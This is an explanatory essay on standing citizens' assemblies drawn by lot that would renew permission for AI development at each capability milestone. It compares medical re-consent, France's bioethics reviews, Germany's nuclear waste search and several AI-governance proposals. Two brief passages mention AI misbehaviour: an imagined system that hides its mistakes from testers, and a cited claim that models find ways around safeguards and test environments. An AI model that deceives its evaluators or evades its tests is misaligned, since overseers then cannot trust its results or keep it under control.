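# Standing citizens' bodies chosen by lot that would re-approve AI development at each capability milestone

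## What would it mean for citizens chosen by lot to renew permission for AI development?

A permanent assembly of ordinary residents, drawn by lottery and replaced in rotation, would vote on whether AI development could continue each time systems reached a defined level of ability. Each approval would cover only one stage, so developers would have to return for the next. Proposals for giving the public a say over AI usually involve asking people only once. No published plan seems to contain every part of this design, which combines the permanent assemblies some writers have designed with the ability thresholds others have proposed as triggers for action.

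The question of public permission comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. About 65,000 people had signed within weeks, according to the Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

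The Statement does not specify who would measure buy-in, how much of it would count as strong, or whether a public that had once agreed could change its mind. Its wording implies that the prohibition ends once both conditions hold, with no provision for bringing it back. In March 2026 a coalition repeated the two conditions in the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, but required consensus that superintelligence "can" be built safely, where the Statement has "will". That is a weaker demand, since a safe method may exist without every developer using it. The buy-in condition did not change and still had no test.

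An opinion poll is the obvious way to test for public buy-in, but respondents have only a few seconds per question and cannot cross-examine anybody. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release for the Statement, reported a US survey in which 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, used the 5% to claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who did not endorse the status quo as an opponent of racing. If the 64% had instead opposed waiting, the signatories would presumably not have accepted the buy-in condition as met.

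"Buy-in" is also ambiguous. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by the blogger thezvi, includes a reaction from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement. He remembers hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas), because otherwise people would be angry and would not let it build the technology. In that sense, a company produces buy-in by persuading people. Buy-in can also mean permission, which people are free to refuse, and Bengio's remark in the press release that the public needs "a much stronger say" fits this second meaning better.

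Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, objected that any working version of the Statement "would not feel nice to sign". He would have said nothing about a flat "never", but he could not see how research would proceed under a rule of "until proven safe". Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That seems a fair defence of a short public statement, and Kokotajlo conceded that it was not a detailed policy proposal. But a conditional prohibition still needs somebody with the authority to declare the condition met. One reader of the same post asked whether any technology, from fire to the cellphone, had ever had public buy-in. If the term means an absence of alarm, probably none has, but a vote with a stated threshold would at least give a definite answer on whether the public had agreed.

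Legislators have so far proposed banning superintelligence without providing for public buy-in. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US bill in September 2026 that would ban it permanently, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Under a permanent ban, there is no point at which public agreement would matter. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar give the agency an advisory board of experts but no citizens' body. A British private member's bill from the same month would also ban superintelligence entirely, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

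The idea that a lottery could supply the missing public voice is older than the Statement. Landemore, Sorota and Tang argued for it in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (June 2023).

### Sortition and the citizens' assembly

Sortition means choosing people for a public task by lottery instead of election or appointment, as with trial juries. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the democracy organisation DemNext, gave the usual argument for it on the podcast Denizen, which is that people drawn by lot cannot be re-elected and so have no campaign to fund or election dates to consider. This argument covers only the pressures that come with elections. A company with billions at stake in a vote would still have reason to try to influence the members, and a lottery only makes it hard to know beforehand who they will be. That protection shrinks once members sit for a year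 or more.

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions. The French climate convention's 150 members met for seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of using selection by lot for AI oversight.

Assemblies usually choose their members by a lottery in two rounds. Organisers send invitations at random, often to thousands of people, and most decline. Those who accept tend to have more schooling and more interest in politics than the general population. So the organisers hold a second draw among the volunteers, known as stratified selection, which is adjusted to make the group match the population on traits such as age, sex and education. If graduates make up 40% of the population and 70% of the volunteers, the adjusted draw gives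 them 60 of 150 seats, while an unadjusted draw would give them about 105. The correction works only on traits that the organisers measure. People of any age or education may decline because they distrust the process, and the remaining volunteers will not represent them.

Next, in the learning stage, members hear from and question specialists, campaigners and people whom the policy would affect. Whoever picks the witnesses has a good deal of influence, so organisers often leave the choice to a panel of people who disagree with one another. Members then deliberate in small groups, each with a facilitator who keeps the most talkative from taking over, and bring their drafts back to the full assembly. They finish by voting on a written text, commonly in secret. The result is usually advice, and elected politicians decide what to do with it.

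A one-off assembly dissolves after it gives its advice. If the government ignores that advice, or the facts change a year later, the assembly no longer exists to object, and a new one meets only if somebody in power wants it. A standing body chosen by lot continues to exist as its members are replaced. It has its own staff, budget and rules, and its members serve in cohorts, each made up of the people who sit together for one term. Belgium has standing bodies, and Paris has a permanent assembly, the subject of an essay by Chwalisz in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*.

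A permanent body could also start work within weeks, because its members and staff would already be in place. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* claims that panels drawn by lot can reconvene fast enough to keep pace with technological change, but that is doubtful for one-off assemblies. The French convention's seven weekends ran from October 2019 to June 2020, and the organisers had to recruit the members before the first one.

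### Capability milestones and renewed authorization

A capability milestone is a defined level of AI ability that would require a new decision by the body once a system reached it. Because votes would depend on events and not dates, members might go two years without a vote and then face two in a season. A milestone could be an AI system that completes a month of software engineering without help, or one that designs its own successor. Companies already set their own thresholds, but Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang object in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that evaluators who judge laboratories by those thresholds cannot reassure a rival. In September 2026, more than 20 national leaders urged UN member states to explore an institution that would convene states when AI systems crossed capability thresholds, CNA reported in *Singapore backs international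 call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. The wording of a milestone can affect when a vote happens. The Institute's Statement concerns AI that beats all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while its press release uses "most", and a system could easily reach the lower threshold years before the higher one.

Renewed authorization is permission that covers development from one milestone to the next, when developers need it again. Similarly, a building inspector may have to approve the foundations before the walls go up. Permission to develop differs from permission to release. The Sanders and Casar bill would require companies to get federal approval before deploying an advanced system, while a vote at a milestone would come earlier, before a company trained anything more capable than what it already had.

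### An imagined cycle

The following case is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a country has a standing body of 150 members. Each serves for eighteen months, and every six months a lottery replaces 50 of them, so at least 100 members always have six months' experience or more. The body has approved development until an AI system can finish, unaided, a software project that would take a skilled engineer a month.

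In March an independent testing institute reports that one company's newest system has reached the milestone, and a public office checks the tests and certifies the result. The earlier permission expires that day. The company may keep selling the models it already sells, but neither it nor its competitors may train a more capable one.

The members meet within two weeks. Over three weekends they hear from the company, the testers, a researcher who thinks the test was too easy, and engineers who expect to lose their jobs. They ask what the system did when it failed and what the company would build next if they agreed. In small groups, they draft a condition that outside testers must have access to the next system while it is still in training. Approval requires 90 votes, or 60% of the members, and 97 vote in favour. Training resumes, and the permission lasts until a system can handle three-month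 projects.

A system reaches the next milestone in August. A lottery in June has replaced 50 members, and this time the testers report that the system hid some of its mistakes from them. Eighty-three members vote yes, a majority but short of the 90 needed, so development past that milestone stops.

The members might also miss their deadline without reaching a decision, in which case a default rule determines whether development continues. Delay helps opponents if the default is to stop, which gives them a reason to call more witnesses, and it helps the company if the default is to continue.

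### Permanence, expiry and binding force

The citizens' body would be permanent, its consent would expire, and its decisions would be binding. People often treat these three features as one, though each can exist without the other two.

A city could have a permanent assembly that only advises. The mayor could shelve its recommendations, and any the mayor adopted would stay in force without a new vote.

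A trial jury's verdict is binding, but the jury disbands after the case and no later jury has to renew an acquittal.

Permission for AI development can expire without a lottery. A parliament could pass an AI law that lapses after three years unless a new majority renews it. A government could also convene a new one-off assembly at each milestone and treat its advice as out of date at the next.

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* describes two intermediate roles. One assembly meets before an emergency and sets the bounds within which officials may then act quickly, and another judges afterwards whether institutions behaved legitimately. Because AI might pass a milestone between two meetings, setting bounds in advance may be more realistic than voting each time. Officials would then apply those bounds, and the citizens would have authorized a range of actions without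 having seen the particular system.

The arguments for permanence, binding force and expiry differ, so it helps to consider them separately. A permanent assembly that works well in a city is evidence that members can rotate without the institution falling apart, but it doesn't reveal much about whether a company or government would obey a refusal. The objection that unelected people should not overrule an elected parliament applies to a body with binding force, not an advisory one. Expiry changes who has to act. If consent never lapses, citizens who grow worried must find a way to reopen the question, against developers who would rather leave it closed. When consent expires and the default is to stop, developers have to return and make their case. But if the vote is only advisory, they can carry on after the consent expires, and the government has to decide whether to stop them.

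## Why ask for permission more than once?

People can agree only to what they know about at the time. A patient who joins a drug trial in January has weighed the side effects her doctors described. If the researchers find in June that the drug damages the heart, they can no longer assume from her January signature that she wants to continue. Citizens who approved AI development at one milestone would be in a similar position. They would have judged the systems that existed then, along with experts' guesses about the next ones, and some of those guesses would turn out wrong once testers could examine the new systems.

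Medical researchers sometimes ask participants for permission again, which is known as re-consent. US federal rules require researchers, where appropriate, to promise participants at the outset that they will be told of significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. When such findings emerge, an ethics committee may ask the researchers to seek everyone's consent again with a revised form, and anyone who dislikes the new terms can leave. New information prompts re-consent much as a capability milestone would prompt a vote.

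Donated tissue is a harder case, because the donor has already handed it over. Researchers can now turn a sample into organoids, small clumps of cells that imitate organs, including the brain. *Publication du rapport de synthèse* (2026), from France's national ethics committee, the CCNE, reports that participants in its 2026 public consultation thought the consent rules had not caught up with samples that laboratories transform, store and reuse for new purposes. An approved AI model raises a similar problem, because a company can use it to help build a successor that nobody has approved.

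The medical comparison gives a reason to ask for permission again, but it doesn't establish who may give it. A trial participant decides for herself and can leave the trial, whereas a citizens' body would decide for millions of people, some of whom would have voted the other way and none of whom could opt out of living alongside advanced AI.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody understands its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, companies, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a government could have planned its cities around something other than the car at little cost, but it did not know about the smog and motorway suburbs that cars would bring.

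A single vote has to come either too early for voters to know much or too late for them to change much. Repeated votes don't remove the dilemma, because members would know a little more but control a little less at each one. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. On that view, a second vote is worth holding only if refusal is still practical by then.

### A two-stage example

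Suppose development has two stages, with invented numbers for the net benefit to society. Stage A yields 10 for certain. Stage B has an 80% chance of yielding 30 and a 20% chance of losing 200, so its average value is 24 minus 40, or minus 16.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One approval covers both stages | 10 + 24 − 40 | −6 |
| Separate approvals; A reveals whether B is safe | 10 + 24 | 34 |
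| Separate approvals; A reveals nothing about B | 10 | 10 |
| Separate approvals; momentum makes refusal impossible | 10 + 24 − 40 | −6 |

If stage A reveals whether B is safe, the body can approve B only when it is safe and avoid the loss of 200. If A reveals nothing, approving B is still a bet worth minus 16, so the members do better to stop and keep their 10. The best arrangement is worth 40 points more than the worst. Of those, 16 come from being able to stop and 24 from learning whether B is safe before deciding.

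A sensible assembly with only one vote would reject the whole package, because zero is better than minus 6. Society would then lose the harmless stage along with the dangerous one. Repeated consent can therefore allow more development than a single vote would, which some people who want AI development to end will consider a disadvantage.

Real tests would be less reliable than this. Suppose the tests in stage A never raise a false alarm but miss some dangerous versions of B. The value of going ahead after a clean result is then 34 minus 40 times the share of dangerous versions they miss. That comes to 30 if the tests catch 90% of the dangerous versions, and 10 if they catch only 40%, which is no better than stopping after A. If they catch fewer than that, the members should stop even when the result is clean. If the bad outcome were minus 1,200 instead of minus 200, even the 90% test would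 only break even with stopping, and someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everybody would choose a far larger loss than that.

Momentum works the same way. If there is some chance that a refusal won't hold, because the company carries on regardless or the government gives in, the value with perfect tests is 34 minus 40 times that chance. Above 85% the value is negative, and the right vote is to refuse stage A. The option to stop later, which people often cite to defend an early approval, therefore supports it in the example only to the extent that a later refusal is likely to hold. Members who doubt that they could enforce one should be stricter at the start.

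Asking again also brings no benefit if the body would approve development regardless of the test results. Each extra vote takes time and money, so it makes sense only where a plausible discovery could change the result.

### Objections to asking again

By the second vote a company has spent heavily, and members may feel that refusing would waste the money. This is the sunk cost fallacy, which a facilitator can quickly explain: money spent on the first stage is gone however they vote, so it has no bearing on whether the second is worth doing. Spending on the second stage before the vote is a more serious problem, because it changes the choice even for members who reason perfectly.

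Suppose B costs 40 to build and then returns 70 if it goes well or does 160 of damage if it doesn't, which gives the same 30 and minus 200 as before. If the company spends 35 of the 40 before the vote, members who count only the remaining 5 face a gain of 65 or a loss of 165, which averages plus 19. They approve a stage that they would have refused at minus 16, although the full cost to society has not changed. So the rules would have to either bar companies from building for the next stage before its vote, or make clear that early spending is at their own risk and tell members to count it. Neither rule would be easy to apply to AI, because the same data centre can serve the current generation of models and the next.

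A body might approve in small steps something it would have refused as a whole. Suppose a different stage B is divided into five steps, each worth 6 but with a 4% chance of losing 200. Each step has an average value of minus 2, so members who calculated this would reject every step. But members could easily dismiss a 4% risk as negligible, and approving all five steps would commit them to roughly a one-in-five chance of disaster.

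The usual remedy is a fixed baseline. At each vote, members would see the total risk since the first approval and consider whether they would accept the whole path as well as the next step. This helps with risks that add up, but less with values that shift as people get used to a technology. Members who have lived with it for ten years may no longer see what bothered their predecessors.

People tire of being asked for permission repeatedly. Turnout falls and journalists lose interest, while companies keep taking part because they have paid staff to do it. A lottery reduces the burden on the public, because a small group does the work and its members change. Milestones also help, because the body meets only when a system reaches one. But the votes may become a formality if systems pass milestones every few months, or if milestones are defined so narrowly that every new model passes one.

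Companies may not invest in stage A if they can't tell whether the public will allow stage B, and then society loses A's 10 as well. Drug companies face a similar problem when they raise money for compounds that regulators may reject at any of several trial phases, though they know in advance roughly what evidence the regulator wants. A citizens' body would be harder to predict, because members can refuse for moral reasons that no test measures. Published criteria, fixed deadlines and a guarantee that an approved stage stays approved until the next milestone would all reduce the uncertainty. Some uncertainty should remain, though, because investors who feel sure of permission for a project with a one-in-five chance of doing enormous damage are pricing it wrongly.

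### France's periodic bioethics reviews

France passed its first bioethics laws in 1994, covering organ transplants, assisted reproduction and respect for the human body, and passed new ones in 2004, 2011 and 2021. The 2004 law required parliament to re-examine it within five years (Vigné, 2019, *Synthèse générale des États généraux de la bioéthique 2018*), and the 2011 law added that a public debate must come before any bioethics reform. The CCNE organises these debates, the États généraux de la bioéthique. When no reform is pending, it must still hold one at least every five years, according to a parliamentary record (Assemblée nationale, 2026).

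The debates have no power to decide. CCNE's *Dossier de presse* (2026) describes them as a time for reflection that informs legislators without replacing them. In its *Rapport de synthèse* (2026), CCNE insists that the exercise is not a poll to find out whether most people are for or against a proposal, and that the committee wants to collect the arguments on each side, including those of minorities. So France repeats the consultation, while legal consent stays with parliament.

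Citizens drawn by lot take part in reviews of France's bioethics law. *Article L1412-3-1 of the French Public Health Code* (French Business Law) provides for conferences of citizens who reflect the diversity of society, receive training and publish an opinion. The 2018 citizens' committee had 22 members (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *États généraux de la bioéthique*). It asked the national ethics committee, the CCNE, to add a permanent citizens' panel and wanted parliament to revise the law every five years (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *L'opinion du comité citoyen*). That October the CCNE was considering a permanent committee (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Pérenniser la réflexion bioéthique*, 2018), but in 2026 it again used a temporary one.

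The 2026 consultation ran from 21 January to 25 May, with 118 hearings and 330 public events that drew about 20,000 people. The new committee had 30 members, drawn by lot from volunteers across mainland France. They met for nine days between February and April at the CESE, a state advisory assembly of employers, unions and associations. One of their two questions was whether France should legalise genetic tests ordered without a prescription. By 20 votes out of 28, they favoured allowing ancestry tests and keeping the ban on medical ones, according to CESE's *Avis du Comité citoyen des États généraux de la bioéthique* (2026).

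They also concluded that people get round the existing ban and that the authorities do not apply the penalties. Lawmakers could not have known this when they imposed the ban. A review can reveal both refusals that aren't working and approvals that have gone wrong, and if permission were sought only once, there would be no occasion to notice either.

However, there is little sign that the debate influenced the resulting law. *Réalité et ambitions de la démocratisation des lois bioéthiques*, a study of the 2021 law, the first to follow the compulsory debate, found that public debate had only a "mild impact" on lawmaking. It also notes that parliament had set itself seven years to revise the previous law.

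It took ten years. The review of the 2004 law, due after five years, had likewise produced a new law only after seven. The 2021 law then required parliament's scientific assessment office to evaluate it within four years, and OPECST's *L'évaluation de l'application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021* (2026), the summary of that evaluation, appeared almost eleven months late. Parliament loses nothing by missing these dates, since the old law stays in force.

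Under that default, practices the law already allows continue without a new vote, while techniques it doesn't allow have to wait, and the courts enforce this. On 25 November 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, confirmed that a clinical trial of screening embryos for abnormal numbers of chromosomes was unlawful (*Le Conseil d’Etat confirme l’illégalité d’un essai sur le DPI-A*, 2026, on the advocacy site Gènéthique). People at that year's consultation had disagreed about the technique, and the limit stayed in force while the argument continued. A default of stopping at the next AI milestone is supposed to work the same way.

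France's bioethics laws can be used to argue for or against approval in small steps. The 2004 law banned research on human embryos, and the 2011 law kept the ban in principle but allowed supervised exceptions, according to CESE's *Qu’est-ce que la bioéthique ?* (2026). Two years later, outside the cycle of reviews, another law authorised research on embryonic stem cells. Someone who opposed the research in 2004 may see a slide that the reviews only slowed down. A supporter may see a country that watched the research and became less worried. The laws fit both accounts, so they can't settle which is right. France has not loosened every restriction, though. Surrogacy is still illegal, and the 2026 participants did not, on the whole, seem to want that changed.

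Egg storage is a clearer warning. Since 2021 women have been able to freeze their eggs without a medical reason, but only in public or non-profit centres, according to Aleteia's *Infertilité* (2026). The subject was still contentious in the 2026 consultation, and the next general revision was not planned until 2028. In November the Senate nevertheless voted to let some for-profit centres store eggs too, through a government amendment to the social security budget, according to Gènéthique's *Conservation des ovocytes par des centres privés à but lucratif* (2026). Both outlets are hostile to the change, but the procedure matters more here than the merits. If a finance bill could permit AI development that a citizens' body had not yet considered, companies would lobby for permission that way.

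There is also some evidence on fatigue, but it is mixed. In 2018, a month before the online consultation closed, 9,700 people had posted 24,000 arguments on its website. In 2026 the CCNE's site received several hundred contributions. The comparison is rough because the committee also ran weekly polls on a phone app in 2026. Attendance at the public events was about the same in both years. *Figli o prodotti “ottimizzati”?* (2026), in the Italian Catholic newspaper Avvenire, described a real risk that the debates would go unnoticed during the French presidential race.

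The calendar is probably the weakest part of the French system as a model for AI. Parliament passed its last bioethics law in August 2021, fifteen months before the release of ChatGPT. According to Vidal's *L'IA et les neurotechnologies, deux sujets en plein essor* (2026), the members of parliament who led the 2026 evaluation described generative AI as having burst into medicine and thought the law had barely begun to deal with the ethical questions. If the revision arrives on time in 2028, it will come more than five years after ChatGPT's release. A capability milestone would have triggered a review much sooner, if someone had defined one in advance.

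### Germany's search for a nuclear waste site

Germany is looking for a place to bury its high-level radioactive waste, which must stay isolated for a million years. The search restarted in 2013 and proceeds in phases, with a parliamentary decision between them. In 2020 the federal company in charge, the BGE, identified 90 areas for further study, covering about 54% of the country. By 2026 it had narrowed this to less than 5%, according to ZDFheute's *Atommüll*. At the end of 2027 it is due to propose a few regions for exploration from the surface. Scientists and the federal regulator will check the proposal, and then the Bundestag, the national parliament, will decide where the second phase takes place. The Bundestag will also make the final decision on the site.

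An independent committee, the Nationales Begleitgremium, watches over the process. Its 18 members serve three-year terms, renewable twice. Both chambers of parliament elect twelve public figures, and the environment minister appoints six ordinary citizens nominated through a public participation procedure (Bundestag, *Wahl zum Nationalen Begleitgremium für die Endlager-Standortauswahl*, 2025). That procedure starts with a random draw, and the participants then choose nominees from among themselves. No member may sit in a legislature or government, or have a financial interest in the choice of site.

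Deuker's *Endlager gesucht* notes that the committee can see every file, question the officials and make recommendations to the Bundestag, but cannot decide anything. Jürgen Rüffer, who is a member and so not a neutral judge of the committee, told Deuker that the search was as transparent as it could be and that secrecy would creep back if nobody kept watch. In Germany the citizens check that the evidence is presented honestly, and elected politicians give the permission. The AI proposal would give both jobs to the citizens.

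For decades the leading candidate in Germany's search for a nuclear waste site was Gorleben, a salt dome in Lower Saxony that the Christian Democrats favoured. The state spent 2.1 billion euros exploring it, and concealment and falsified expert reports destroyed local trust. In 2020 Gorleben dropped out of the search because scientists considered it unsuitable. So a country can abandon a project after spending billions on it. But this happened only after the law had restarted the search across all of Germany, so that Gorleben had to compete with every other site. Had officials kept asking whether to take one more step at Gorleben, the money already spent would have counted in its favour each time.

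The new process hasn't yet passed the most important test of repeated consent, because thirteen years after the restart the Bundestag still hasn't voted on which regions go forward. Nobody knows whether it would refuse a proposal from the BGE or how a refusal would affect the timetable. Every result so far has also been based on geology, and excluding land above old mines or near volcanoes upsets few people, so the political conflict will start when regions are named.

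Delay has already put pressure on Germany's search for a nuclear waste site. The law aimed to choose one by 2031, but a draft amendment in March 2026 dropped that date as unrealistic and incompatible with finding the best possible site (Deutschlandfunk, *Atommüll-Endlager*, 2026). By July the environment minister, Carsten Schneider, had a bill that set 2050 as the limit, while some experts expected the search to last until 2074 (Deutschlandfunk, *Lubmin*, 2026).

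Schneider wants to save time by leaving out the exploratory mines and relying on test boreholes, which he says newer science has made good enough. He may be right, but in the two-stage example, this would change how much stage A reveals before the vote on stage B. Developers waiting for a citizens' vote on AI would have the same incentive to save time by asking for shorter tests.

Waiting also has consequences. While the search goes on, the waste sits in sixteen above-ground storage sites. Their licences will run out before any repository opens, and the authorities plan to review and renew them.

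## Which existing proposals for AI come closest?

In France and Germany, citizens drawn by lot help review each new stage, but parliament gives permission. A few writers want such citizens to have more power over AI. In June, *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposed the People's AI Constitution Council, the plan that shares the most features with a milestone body. Kevin Frazier directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas.

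### A council that chooses constitutions for AI models

An AI constitution is a document setting out the values and rules that a company trains its AI model to follow. Anthropic publishes one for its model, Claude, and other leading laboratories have equivalents. Frazier objects that a few private companies write these documents, although everybody has to live with the results.

His Council would consist of 100 people, chosen at random to represent the US population, who would serve for two years. Before their term began, they would spend three months learning how AI works and then how constitutions shape it. Experts in government and industry would compile the material, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, would vet it. Each new cohort could train while the previous one was still sitting.

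The members would then choose three constitutions without drafting any themselves. Candidate constitutions could come from the leading AI companies, a handful of non-profit and university research groups, or any member of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. An ordinary campaign would find that many hard to collect, since even the *Statement on Superintelligence* had only about 65,000 in its first weeks. A company with millions of users could do it much more easily.

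CAISI would check whether each candidate lacked anything important and how models trained on it behaved, but would have no vote. The three winners would stay in force for two years, after which the next Council could keep, amend or replace them. If advances in AI made one of them inadequate sooner, CAISI could recall the Council and suggest amendments.

This recall power resembles a capability milestone, but nobody would define the triggering capability level in advance. CAISI would have to decide that capabilities had changed enough, and a government that wanted development to continue could choose not to recall the Council. Until somebody recalled it, the old constitutions would stay in force, so development would continue by default.

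The government would buy only models that followed one of the chosen constitutions, but no law would require companies to use these constitutions. Frazier expects few companies to give up federal contracts, and he thinks large firms and non-profits would come to prefer models that met the same standard. Both predictions seem plausible, but he also accepts that developers could keep offering models trained to other standards. A company could therefore sell an approved model to federal agencies and a different one to everybody else. A company that earned, say, 2% of its revenue from the federal government could ignore the Council at little cost.

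The Council differs from a milestone body mainly in the question its members answer. They would decide which values a model should follow, and a company could make the next model far more capable without changing the model's constitution. Since the Council's job is to pick three documents, it could not decide that development should stop.

The plan also depends on models doing what their constitutions require. Frazier considers constitutions very effective and calls Anthropic's recent models arguably its best aligned so far, though he says experts at the companies would not claim to have solved alignment. By September, Landemore and Tang were writing that AI models had begun to find ways around safeguards and test environments. To the extent that models can do this, choosing a good constitution gives the public less control than it seems to. Frazier presents the Council as a sketch and acknowledges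 that it may have fatal flaws.

### A global consultation in three tiers

Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist who helps to design citizens' assemblies, proposes starting at the global level in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026). Her process has three tiers, each slower and more thorough than the last. Given a few years, she would still prefer what she and colleagues called for in 2023, assemblies in as many countries as possible, leading up to a global one. She now doubts that there is time, so she would begin with whatever is fastest.

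In the first tier, AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, and Google's Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly as many people in a month. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months, broken down by region to keep disagreements visible. In the second tier, people would debate the draft together online in real time, with AI facilitators. The third tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a global citizens' assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

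Landemore herself objects that the people who use chatbots are not a fair sample of humanity, and that the models that summarise their answers have their own leanings. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's. It would also be hard, she notes, to trace how millions of answers became one text. She suggests having several models debate each other, which would leave a record of the disagreements, but admits that a few companies would still control all of them.

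On representation, Landemore replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion without voiding the documents. But women waited a very long time for that correction. Landemore proposes the quick first tier because she thinks there may be only a few years, and if she is right, a bad first draft might do harm before anyone could amend it.

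The finished constitution would bind governments only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but campaigners could cite it, and Landemore hopes that states or companies that ignored it would suffer damage to their reputations, lose access to joint safety research and get worse terms for chips. The process does not depend on what AI systems can do, and its tiers would refine a single statement of principles, whereas a milestone body would decide at each stage whether AI development should continue.

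### An assembly to set the pace

Seven weeks later Landemore and Audrey Tang wrote about the speed of AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang doubted that this would be enough, because the US and China each fear that the other would use any slowdown to get ahead. They think an assembly that represented humanity's diversity and was independent of companies and governments could bring about a slowdown that the executives could not.

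They base this on the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau that game theorists use. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will take the hare.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each get 4 if both slow down. A country that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gets 0. Slowing down is worth 4 times the probability that the other country does too, so it beats racing only if that probability is above 75%. Each country would slow down without being forced, but only if it were fairly sure the other would too. Landemore and Tang say this confidence requires verification and a witness every side believes. Outside evaluators with access to the companies' systems could provide the verification,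 and the assembly would presumably be the witness.

The argument fails if racing while the other country slows down is worth more than slowing down together. Each country will then race even when it is certain that the other will slow down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a trusted witness doesn't help with it. Landemore and Tang reject these payoffs because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Whether they are right depends less on the actual danger than on how dangerous officials in Washington and Beijing think the technology is. An official who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will be safe and dominant has a reason to race even if the other country slows down, unlike in a stag hunt.

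This assembly's decision would be closer to a milestone vote than anything Frazier's Council would do. However, Landemore and Tang explicitly look for a way out that doesn't rely on coercion, so a refusal would seem to work through trust rather than law.

### A regulator with an assembly as its legislature

AIRA is a 38-page design for an Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority, which would make rules for AI companies around the world. It names no authors. It was probably a student project, because its bibliography includes a link through Yale's library system and a Yale lecture that Landemore gave in February 2023, and most of the web pages it lists were retrieved that April. It describes the Authority as already established, but it reads as a proposal.

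Its General Assembly would have 1,170 members, six from each of 195 countries. Organisers would pick six random points on a population map of each country and recruit one person at each point, a method borrowed from the 2021 Global Assembly on the climate. Members would meet in person for seven hours a day over two weeks, spending roughly the first week learning and the second deliberating. They would meet for 98 hours at most, compared with the climate assembly's 68 hours over eleven weeks. Adopting a set of rules would require the votes of two-thirds of the members, or 780 people.

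An entirely new cohort would come to the next session. The design avoids staggered terms so that everybody serves for the same length of time, and the experts would provide continuity. Companies would nominate some of those experts, as would universities and research institutions. The experts could not vote, but they would be the only people there who had attended the last session, which would give them a lot of influence over a group with one week's training.

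The choice of 1,170 seats rests on a mistake. The document notes that a sample of 1,067 can represent the world's population to within 3 percentage points, but this is true only if everyone has the same chance of selection. Under this proposal, China, India and the US, with more than a third of the world's people, would have 18 seats between them. There is a case for this allocation, as the document argues, because small countries would otherwise go unheard. But the assembly would then represent countries, and its votes would not show what most people in the world want.

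A committee of 25 people would check whether companies complied, and could fine them. Its members would be nominated experts, subject to a two-thirds vote of the assembly, because the designers wanted speed there rather than deliberation. Repeated offences would go to international arbitration, in which each side picks one arbitrator and those two pick a third. Courts in 172 countries enforce arbitration awards under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, so a company that lost could not escape by keeping its assets in one friendly country. No parliament would need to approve AIRA's rules.

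Arbitration works only on parties that have agreed to it. AIRA's designers expect companies to sign up because customers would trust them more and because an outside body would take the blame for hard decisions. Those are reasons for a company to accept rules on privacy or transparency, but much weaker reasons to accept a body that could halt its main product. The company most determined to race would be the least likely to sign.

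The assembly would meet irregularly, when public demand and an agenda-setting process prompted it. A large jump in AI capability might well create that demand, but reaching a particular capability level would not require anyone to convene a cohort.

### Which features are missing?

The three most fully specified designs compare with a milestone body as follows.

| Proposal | Chosen by lot | Standing | Triggered by capability | Binding |
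|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frazier's Council | Yes | Yes, in two-year cohorts | Partly: CAISI may recall it | Only for models sold to the federal government |
| Landemore's three tiers | In the third tier | No | No | No |
| AIRA | Yes, apart from the committee | Partly: a new cohort for each session | No | Only on companies that accept its authority |

No existing proposal combines all four features. Frazier's comes closest, and its constitutions expire, which is a form of renewed authorization. But no proposal requires its members to meet when AI reaches a predefined capability level, and none can stop a company that hasn't agreed to be stopped. That second limitation applies to Landemore and Tang's assembly if it relies on trust alone.

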